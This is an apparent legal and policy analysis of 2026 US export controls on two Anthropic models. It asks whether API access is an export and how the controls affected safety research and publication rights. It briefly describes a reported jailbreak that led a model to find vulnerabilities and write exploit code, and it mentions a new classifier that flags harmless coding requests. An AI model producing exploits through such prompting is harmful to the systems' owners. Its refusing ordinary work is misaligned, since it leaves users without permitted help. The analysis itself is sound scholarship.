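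Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Pressure to lift the order came quickly. That Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and on 18 June four members of the House asked Lutnick to explain his legal basis. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

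Four days later he announced that the controls in the first letter "are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to selected partners | Open to the public |
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for every foreign person; off for all users | Licence needed for every foreign person; off for all users |
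| 26 to 30 June | No licence needed for approved organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence still needed; off for all users |
| From 30 June | No licence needed; back for some US organisations, with international partners still waiting | No licence needed; back for the public on 1 July |

The withdrawal had conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. The commitments go further than the order, which covered only two models.

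### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic reacted.

Rozenshtein summarises the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The letter had a different emphasis. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military-intelligence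 users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a model without working safeguards would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could also find.

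In its account of 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models.

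If those tests are right, the order kept very little from a Chinese intelligence service, because the service could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic was testing its own product, though officials have offered nothing comparable in reply. The government could also argue that the particular bugs didn't matter much, because someone else might use the same weakness to reach more dangerous abilities. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

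This reflects a disagreement about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental test, based on what a model adds to the tools adversaries already have, from a capability test, based only on whether the model can do something sensitive. Anthropic's defence works under the incremental test but is nearly irrelevant under the capability test. Hoefer thinks the capability test deserves more credit than its critics give it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The capability test would also cover nearly every frontier model, yet Commerce sent this letter to only one company.

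The timing is disputed too. Sacks described a request that Anthropic turned down, but a person close to the company told Reuters the administration made contact on the Friday of the letter. If both are right, Anthropic had a few hours to respond. The same person said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

Hoefer mentions another possible explanation, a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events suggest retaliation, but they don't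 show why Lutnick acted.

### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that authorises controls, including interim ones, on emerging and foundational technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

But section 4817 has its own procedure for deciding what counts as an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public-notice process before identifying the models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, hardly long enough for notice and comments. Commerce might argue that an earlier, broader identification of AI as an emerging technology was enough,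 but the 2018 list of AI subjects was only a request for comments.

The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user of certain countries. The text on BIS's website, which lists amendments up to September 2022, covers ten countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

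Critics object that Lutnick used a rule about ten countries to restrict everyone who isn't American. A Canadian citizen at Anthropic needed a licence to open Fable 5, although Canada isn't on the list and has no connection with the agencies the rule names. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of rule odd and notes that Lutnick didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

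Commerce has a partial answer, because paragraph (b) limits who the feared final user is but not where the export goes first. A Russian intelligence officer could use an account registered in Portugal, so a requirement that covered only Russia would be easy to avoid. BIS also doesn't have to name a particular use if it fears a particular kind of user. This argument justifies controls on exports to some third countries, but it is much weaker for a known employee in San Francisco, because the department would need some reason to think the employee might pass the model on. It also requires a loose reading of "specific", since Lutnick's letter covered every export of the models to anyone.

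Section 744.22 would also have made licences hard to get. BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, and the only licence exception is a narrow part of License Exception GOV. Formally, Anthropic would have had to overcome that presumption for each British or Indian engineer. Lutnick removed the licence requirement for those engineers on 26 June for Mythos 5 and on 30 June for Fable 5.

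Both grounds also depend on the models being items that the EAR cover. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, and that Lutnick didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce could reply that a model is software, which is itself an item and doesn't have to be necessary for anything else. That would strengthen its case on exports abroad but weaken it inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule covers only source code and technology.

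*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in section 734.7, the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, since giving people API access doesn't publish a model.

### Is an answer from a model a "release"?

The order may not have covered ordinary use of the models. The sentence that Bloomberg quotes requires a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" and doesn't mention prompts, chatbots or access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at Commerce, told Gizmodo that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On his reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for the public and restricted only the people who handle the weights. The risk of criminal penalties may explain why the company didn't try this.

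The second letter suggests that Commerce did mean to cover access. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that there were now safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He then removed the licence requirement for those partners, which would have been unnecessary if using the model had never needed one.

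The best argument for treating access as a release is that distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without the weights leaving the server. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce part of the technology, giving access to the answers releases the technology.

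A release under section 734.15 requires an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of either. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the architecture. BIS said in its 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, and the chance that a user will one day distil a model looks like potential access. *Harvard Law Review* compares distilling a model to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from a compiled program, yet BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. It would be strange to treat the equally laborious extraction of a model's abilities as a release.

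The comparison with object code helps only with foreign nationals in the United States, because the exclusion doesn't apply to exports abroad. For users abroad, the stronger authority is the BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud isn't subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS has also taken the position that hosting software on an American server for foreign users isn't an export, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

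API access to a closed model appears to meet those conditions. Users can't download the model, and an API key gives them access to a service rather than unlocking a copy of a program. The remaining condition, about controlled technology, depends on what the model writes. If a user abroad gets a detailed, working exploit that nobody has published, that answer might be controlled technology, but then the export would be the answer, not the model.

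The opinions have a weakness as precedents for AI because, when BIS wrote them, hosted software did roughly what its makers had programmed it to do. A model can produce technical material that its developer has never seen, so the developer can't promise that users won't receive controlled material. Commerce could fairly say that the opinions didn't address this. That argument would be more convincing if the department had made it publicly, since all three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June and companies had relied on them for years.

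The House has also acted as though BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that BIS needs more authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote doesn't settle what ECRA, enacted in 2018, means.

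These arguments suggest roughly the following answers. All but the first row are inferences from the rules and opinions, and no court or BIS decision on AI models confirms them.

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a customer's server in Dublin | The whole model | Yes |
| A Brazilian engineer opens the weights in San Francisco | The weights | Probably, if weights are technology; not if they are object code |
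| A developer in Toronto asks the model to tidy some code | An answer | Probably not |
| An Indian student in Boston asks the same thing | An answer | Probably not |
| A company in Shanghai collects millions of answers to train a rival model | Answers that transfer some of the model's abilities | Disputed |
| A user abroad obtains a working, unpublished exploit | Possibly controlled technology | Perhaps, but only that answer |

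The Shanghai company is Commerce's strongest example, but it doesn't justify the whole order, because a limit on bulk querying would address distillation without blocking the developer in Toronto. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. The legal case therefore depends heavily on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

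Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. OFAC already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia, so controlling a service would be less unusual for it. But its statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The under secretary's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that there had been no interagency review and that Kessler thought the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

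This may well be correct for section 744.22(b), where BIS acts by notifying a company, but it leaves open the House members' question about the process in section 4817. If Commerce skipped that process, its position would be safer relying on section 744.22 alone, the provision with the ten countries.

Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, makes such assessments.

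That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company says CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps CAISI was worried about what the model could do without safeguards, or changed its mind after more testing. Publishing the evaluation behind the June letter would clear this up.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may show the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that developers now understand that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they ignore the arrangement. A company that hears this will probably treat the voluntary arrangement as close to a requirement. OpenAI had already limited its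 GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without an export order.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software drafts and manages legal cases, filed a complaint over the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (case number 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the judge to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Anthropic itself didn't sue, as far as is publicly known.

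Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building it into its products. Every customer lost access, so TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* can't be quite right in attributing Legion's loss to its developers in Canada. But even if Anthropic had found a way to check nationality and let Americans back in, those developers would still have had to wait for a licence.

Legion LegalTech argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the order goes beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials that Congress has protected from this sort of control. The classification argument may be weaker than it sounds, because an is-informed letter under section 744.22 can cover any item subject to the EAR, including one with no entry on the control list. Legion's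 better argument is that access isn't an export at all.

The status of the case is unclear, as there seem to be no reports of a ruling or dismissal. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so it could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that a defendant shouldn't escape a lawsuit by stopping voluntarily when it is free to start again, and it could cite Lutnick's statement that he might reimpose the controls. Courts accept that argument in some cases, but mootness would give the judge a fairly easy way to avoid a difficult question about AI and national security.

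### What the November rule changes

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 also concerns remote access, in this case to computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

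The rule controls rented computing power by requiring licences for the chips that supply it. An exporter shipping advanced chips to a data centre in Norway now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Shanghai. The same applies to customers headquartered in Macau or any other group D:5 country, or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A small Chinese safety group that rents a few dozen chips should fall well below it.

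BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Some affected companies have 90 days to comply with certain requirements.

Wiley thinks the rule "materially narrows" the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The rule's design arguably supports the view that access isn't an export. To stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely, BIS put a condition on shipping the chips and didn't declare remote use an export. If it had already had the power that Lutnick seemed to claim in June, it could have regulated the rental directly. This is only an inference, and BIS may have chosen to regulate hardware because it is easier to track.

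Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes a licence requirement for sending prompts to a model. The rule therefore doesn't require an alignment researcher in Shanghai to get a BIS licence to use an American model through an API, though the developer may refuse to serve users in China. A developer that runs its model in an overseas data centre for a very large Chinese customer might be supplying that customer with computing power, in which case the rule could restrict the developer's supply of chips. Even then, the rule wouldn't make each answer an export.

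### What the order did to safety work

The clearest effect was on Anthropic's own foreign staff. From 12 June they needed a licence to use either model, while the company spent the next two and a half weeks trying to repair Fable 5. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The relief of 26 June let foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but not Fable 5. A British engineer, for example, could then study the underlying model but still needed a licence to test the new classifier on Fable 5.

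This probably slowed the repair, as Rozenshtein had feared, though Anthropic hasn't reported a delay or said how many of the people involved were foreign. But Lutnick's letter covered only the two models, so a foreign engineer could probably still have designed the classifier, tested it on an older Claude model and discussed the results with American colleagues who had access to the restricted models.

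Foreign evaluators had fewer ways to work around the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and private groups. After 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute test them again, while CAISI could test both the old and new safeguards. No public account shows that the institute had to abandon a particular test, so the damage to its work is an inference.

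The European Union's experience is better evidence. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. All the organisations approved on 26 June were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to bring back its international partners, even though it no longer needed a licence for them. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

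The settlement may widen this gap. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, help with testing from its technical staff, and significant computing power. It made no matching promise to foreign institutes in that announcement. They can still reach their own agreements with the company, but a new letter could interrupt them without warning.

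Outside researchers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. If a group in Toronto had begun a month-long study on 10 June of how often Fable 5 hides mistakes in its code, the group would have had two days of data before the shutdown. When the model came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and passes blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users get a notice when this happens. If the group ignored those notices, some of its later results would describe Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and even the rest might not be comparable with the first two days.

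The episode could also make people less willing to report jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, the government learned of it, and within days nobody could use the model. An independent researcher who finds a similar weakness may now wonder whether reporting it will end their own access, especially if they aren't American. There is no evidence yet that anyone has kept quiet for this reason. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 directly to the company.

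As of December 2026, a foreign researcher doesn't need a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, though the developer still decides who gets an account. Access could still stop in the middle of a project, so a foreign institute planning a long study could run part of it on an open-weight model. A letter to the developer wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

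## Can the government require permission before safety research is published?

Publishing a method takes it outside the EAR, but until then it may be subject to them. BIS could therefore send a lab a letter requiring a licence for any export of unpublished work. The Commerce Department sent a similar letter about two Claude models in June 2026. The regulations don't make clear whether such a letter could stop the lab from posting the work publicly. Under the First Amendment, the government probably can't require permission to publish an ordinary alignment paper. Such a requirement is more likely to be constitutional for working code, and more likely still for model weights.

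### Does posting a paper need a licence?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came close to answering this question in 2016, when it rewrote its definition of "published". One commenter pointed out that people could apparently free unclassified technology from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) just by publishing it, and another called internet posting a "loophole". BIS kept the definition anyway and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. It did not add a requirement to ask permission before publishing, but it also didn't say outright that publishing needs no licence. The closest statement to that is still the older official answer about the researcher with an Energy Department grant.

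The better reading of the export rules is that ordinary online posting doesn't need a licence. BIS could argue that uploading a file is an export in the instant before the file counts as published, since it has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. But section 734.17, which covers listed encryption software, expressly counts putting the software on a website that people abroad can reach as an export. The general definition of an export has no such wording, and it would be odd to spell this out for encryption if all posting already needed a licence. A letter that expressly forbade publication would test this reading.

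The arms rules (ITAR) are stricter, since an internet release generally needs government approval to count as public. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to state explicitly that information released without authorisation would not count as public, whoever paid for the work. The department maintained that this was already the law. BIS had proposed nothing similar but received thirty comments against the idea, and replied that they concerned the ITAR. In its final rule, the State Department (2016) left the definition of "public domain" for later.

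The department had already used the arms rules against files on the open internet. In May 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas group that had posted designs for a 3D-printed pistol, to take them down while officials decided whether the rules covered them. The group complied and sued two years later. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit, because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the group's interest in posting. It didn't decide whether the restriction was constitutional. When the parties settled in 2018, the group's files had been offline for most of five years without a final ruling that the restriction was lawful.

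### What the Justice Department told the agencies

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that stops people from speaking, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

When the government requires a license for speech, it must provide procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the ban was justified. Under export licensing, by contrast, the exporter has to apply, wait, and start any lawsuit itself. ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on challenging federal agencies in court, although constitutional claims probably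 remain possible.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, raised these problems several times. In 1978 it considered whether the arms rules could require a licence to share cryptographic ideas. According to the Knight Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office concluded that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint without meaningful safeguards. But it thought the government might be able to fix the system with more precise standards and a duty to seek prompt court review of each refusal.

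The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) set out when a licence requirement is acceptable. Its main example was Edler Industries, an American company that had helped a French firm with aerospace technology after the State Department refused it a licence. The department thought the government could license technical advice given under a contract like Edler's, because the advice is part of a larger transaction that the government may regulate. It thought much the same about technical information in sales material. But it considered a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional for a person with no connection to a foreign enterprise, even if she knows that someone abroad may use what she discloses.

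Four weeks later the office applied this reasoning to the EAR in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981). The Commerce Department had drafted rules that let people share basic research freely but required a licence for much applied research. The office doubted that courts would make a professor get a licence before teaching foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. In its view, the government also could not bar a scientist in advance from telling foreign colleagues about an experiment that might help produce a high-technology item. The office thought a licensing system could cover only exports "very likely to produce grave harm", such as giving an adversary technical data with direct military uses.

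An alignment researcher who posts a paper publicly is much closer to that scientist than to Edler, while a lab that trains a foreign company's engineers under contract is closer to Edler.

These opinions are advice and don't bind courts. They also dealt with drafts that were broader than today's EAR, whose fundamental research exclusion can cover applied research too. But a letter forbidding publication would bring back the problem the office had identified. The office also thought the government could punish a much wider range of disclosures afterwards than it could stop beforehand, for example where the exporter knows that the result will probably harm national security.

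### Three cases about technical publications

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets it ask a court to stop the disclosure of Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help another country build the bomb sooner and that nobody could undo the harm.

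The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. Warren's decision therefore binds no other court. It still shows that a judge may block a technical article, even one assembled from public sources, if the feared harm is large enough. But Warren relied partly on a statute that expressly authorised the injunction, and neither ECRA nor any other export-control law has a comparable provision for AI research.

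**Bernstein v. Department of Justice** concerned an encryption method called Snuffle, which Daniel Bernstein devised in the early 1990s as a mathematics student at Berkeley. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, the department said he would need one to export the paper, the source code or the instructions. He sued in 1995. During the case, the government moved encryption to the EAR and dropped its claim over the paper, so the dispute became about source code.

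In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, applications referred to the President had no deadline, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court. The judges limited their ruling to encryption source code and gave no opinion on object code.

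That ruling is no longer law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the panel never did because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. In 2003, a district judge dismissed what remained of the case. The district court's earlier rulings for Bernstein may persuade other judges but don't bind them. This leaves an important gap in the law because most of the leading American AI labs are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling would have bound federal district courts.

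**Junger v. Daley.** Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that he would need one for the same chapter in electronic form if it contained listed software. (The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this distinction between print and electronic form in its 2016 rule.)

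In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding is still binding there. But the court also noted that code makes computers do things, so it applied a test that is easier for the government to meet than the one for ordinary text. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it without burdening more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed, and did not decide whether the licence requirement met this test.

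The encryption disputes of the 1990s did not settle whether the government can require a licence to publish, because in both cases it changed the rules before an appeals court had finally decided the question. The government does control some code, but Hoefer overstates the outcome of the disputes in writing that they settled that it can control intangible code.

A later copyright case helps the government more. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the injunction targeted what the program did. A judge issued that injunction after a trial, so the case doesn't show that an agency could impose the same ban by letter.

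### The Berman Amendment

Congress has also protected publications by statute. The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress broadened in 1994, bars the President from using the main sanctions statute to regulate, directly or indirectly, trade in "informational materials". These materials include publications, films, photographs and artworks in any format.

The EAR lack this limit, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the Claude order notes, but ECRA incorporates it by reference. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b), the government generally may not use ECRA to control an item that the sanctions statute's exemptions protect, and section 4817 has a similar exception for emerging technologies. A lab that received a letter about a paper could therefore raise the Berman Amendment as well as the Constitution.

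The amendment may protect less than it appears to. It leaves out exports controlled for national security under the Export Administration Act of 1979, but ECRA repealed most of that Act in 2018. If the exception disappeared with the Act, BIS would struggle to restrict any document. Courts seem more likely to apply the exception to the controls that replaced the old ones, since Congress can hardly have meant to exempt every weapons-related blueprint. The amendment would then not protect most listed technology, though a lab would have a better argument that it protects an alignment method that isn't on the control list.

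OFAC exempts informational materials only if they already exist, as a finished paper does. Answers that a model hasn't yet written don't qualify, which weakens Legion LegalTech's argument that the June order restricted informational materials.

### From voluntary review to the December 2026 findings

Cryptographers once accepted a form of government review that no law required. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, warned the IEEE that papers at an upcoming symposium might violate the arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. The NSA then looked for a less confrontational arrangement, and the American Council on Education convened a study group.

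In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold passages. An author who disagreed could go to an advisory committee, and could publish regardless of the committee's answer. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part for a few years, but the arrangement later fell out of use.

Publication could also depend on the researcher's employer. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, and Xerox agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it online.

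Something similar happened on a much larger scale in late 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

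Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Because the unpublished weaknesses concern cryptography that is in use, there is a good reason to give defenders time to respond, whether or not the government asks.

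The government advised on the announcement, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also asked the labs to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. It also reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

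| | Review proposed in 1981 | NSA requests in 2026 | A BIS letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Finished manuscripts | Research as well as disclosure | Exports of a named item |
| May the recipient refuse? | Yes | Apparently | No |
| Who hears an objection? | An advisory committee | Nobody, as far as is known | BIS, or a judge if the company sues |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None announced | Civil or criminal |

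A government request isn't a prior restraint if the company is free to refuse. But officials can't avoid the First Amendment by making threats informally. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that a state commission's "advice" to book distributors was unconstitutional censorship, because police visits followed it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may persuade but not coerce.

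No public evidence shows that the NSA threatened anyone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions about encryption. But a judge would have to consider that the labs had watched Commerce shut off two models in June, and that the administration has, according to VandeHei, "rejected or pulled back several models". An employee who wanted to publish would have a harder time than the company, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict private employers.

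Compulsory rules would be easier to challenge than voluntary ones. Requiring labs to tell the NSA about a finding before publication would burden them less than requiring them to wait for its approval, which would be a prior restraint. Classification isn't an obvious alternative, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A lab's own mathematics would qualify only if the lab did the work for the government or accepted its control.

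The EAR may already restrict some of this work. The control list covers tools for defeating encryption under 5A004 and related technology under 5E002, but it has no entry for alignment methods. Explaining an unpublished attack to a foreign colleague might therefore need a licence, unless an exception applies. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

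Withholding the details has caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge the threat. Withholding the details also may not keep the discovery secret for long. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic-curve encryption. Morland had worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design in a similar way.

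### A theory paper, test code and weights

BIS might send a San Francisco lab a letter telling it not to publish three things without a licence: a paper on why trained models might hide their goals, a program that tests whether an AI agent can break into a computer, and the weights of the model used in the experiments.

The lab would very probably win on the theory paper, because the paper is ordinary scientific speech and the lab isn't helping any particular foreign enterprise. The government would have to show something close to the immediate and grave danger required by the Pentagon Papers test, and a general fear that the theory might help a rival train better models isn't enough. The government might have a case against an appendix with a working attack on encryption that banks still use, but only against the appendix. In *Progressive*, the government had offered to help rewrite the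 article without the secret passages.

The outcome for the **test code** is less certain. If the program only sends prompts and scores answers, the government would struggle to show any harm. If it also writes and delivers working exploits, the government can rely on *Corley* and argue that it is restricting a tool. The lab would cite *Junger*, show that other researchers read the source code to check the method, and point to similar tools already public. The lab's case would be weaker if it released only a compiled version. No appellate decision on export licences for source code binds a California judge, so the result might depend on how much the program can do and how quickly the government must justify its refusal in court.

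The lab could publish the paper with a description of the algorithm while it argued about the program. In the 1990s the makers of PGP, an encryption program, exported their source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

The government is most likely to succeed in requiring permission to publish a model's weights. No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects them. People don't read billions of numbers as they read source code, and releasing the weights mainly lets others run the model. A judge might well treat a licence requirement as a control on a product, so the rules on prior restraint wouldn't apply.

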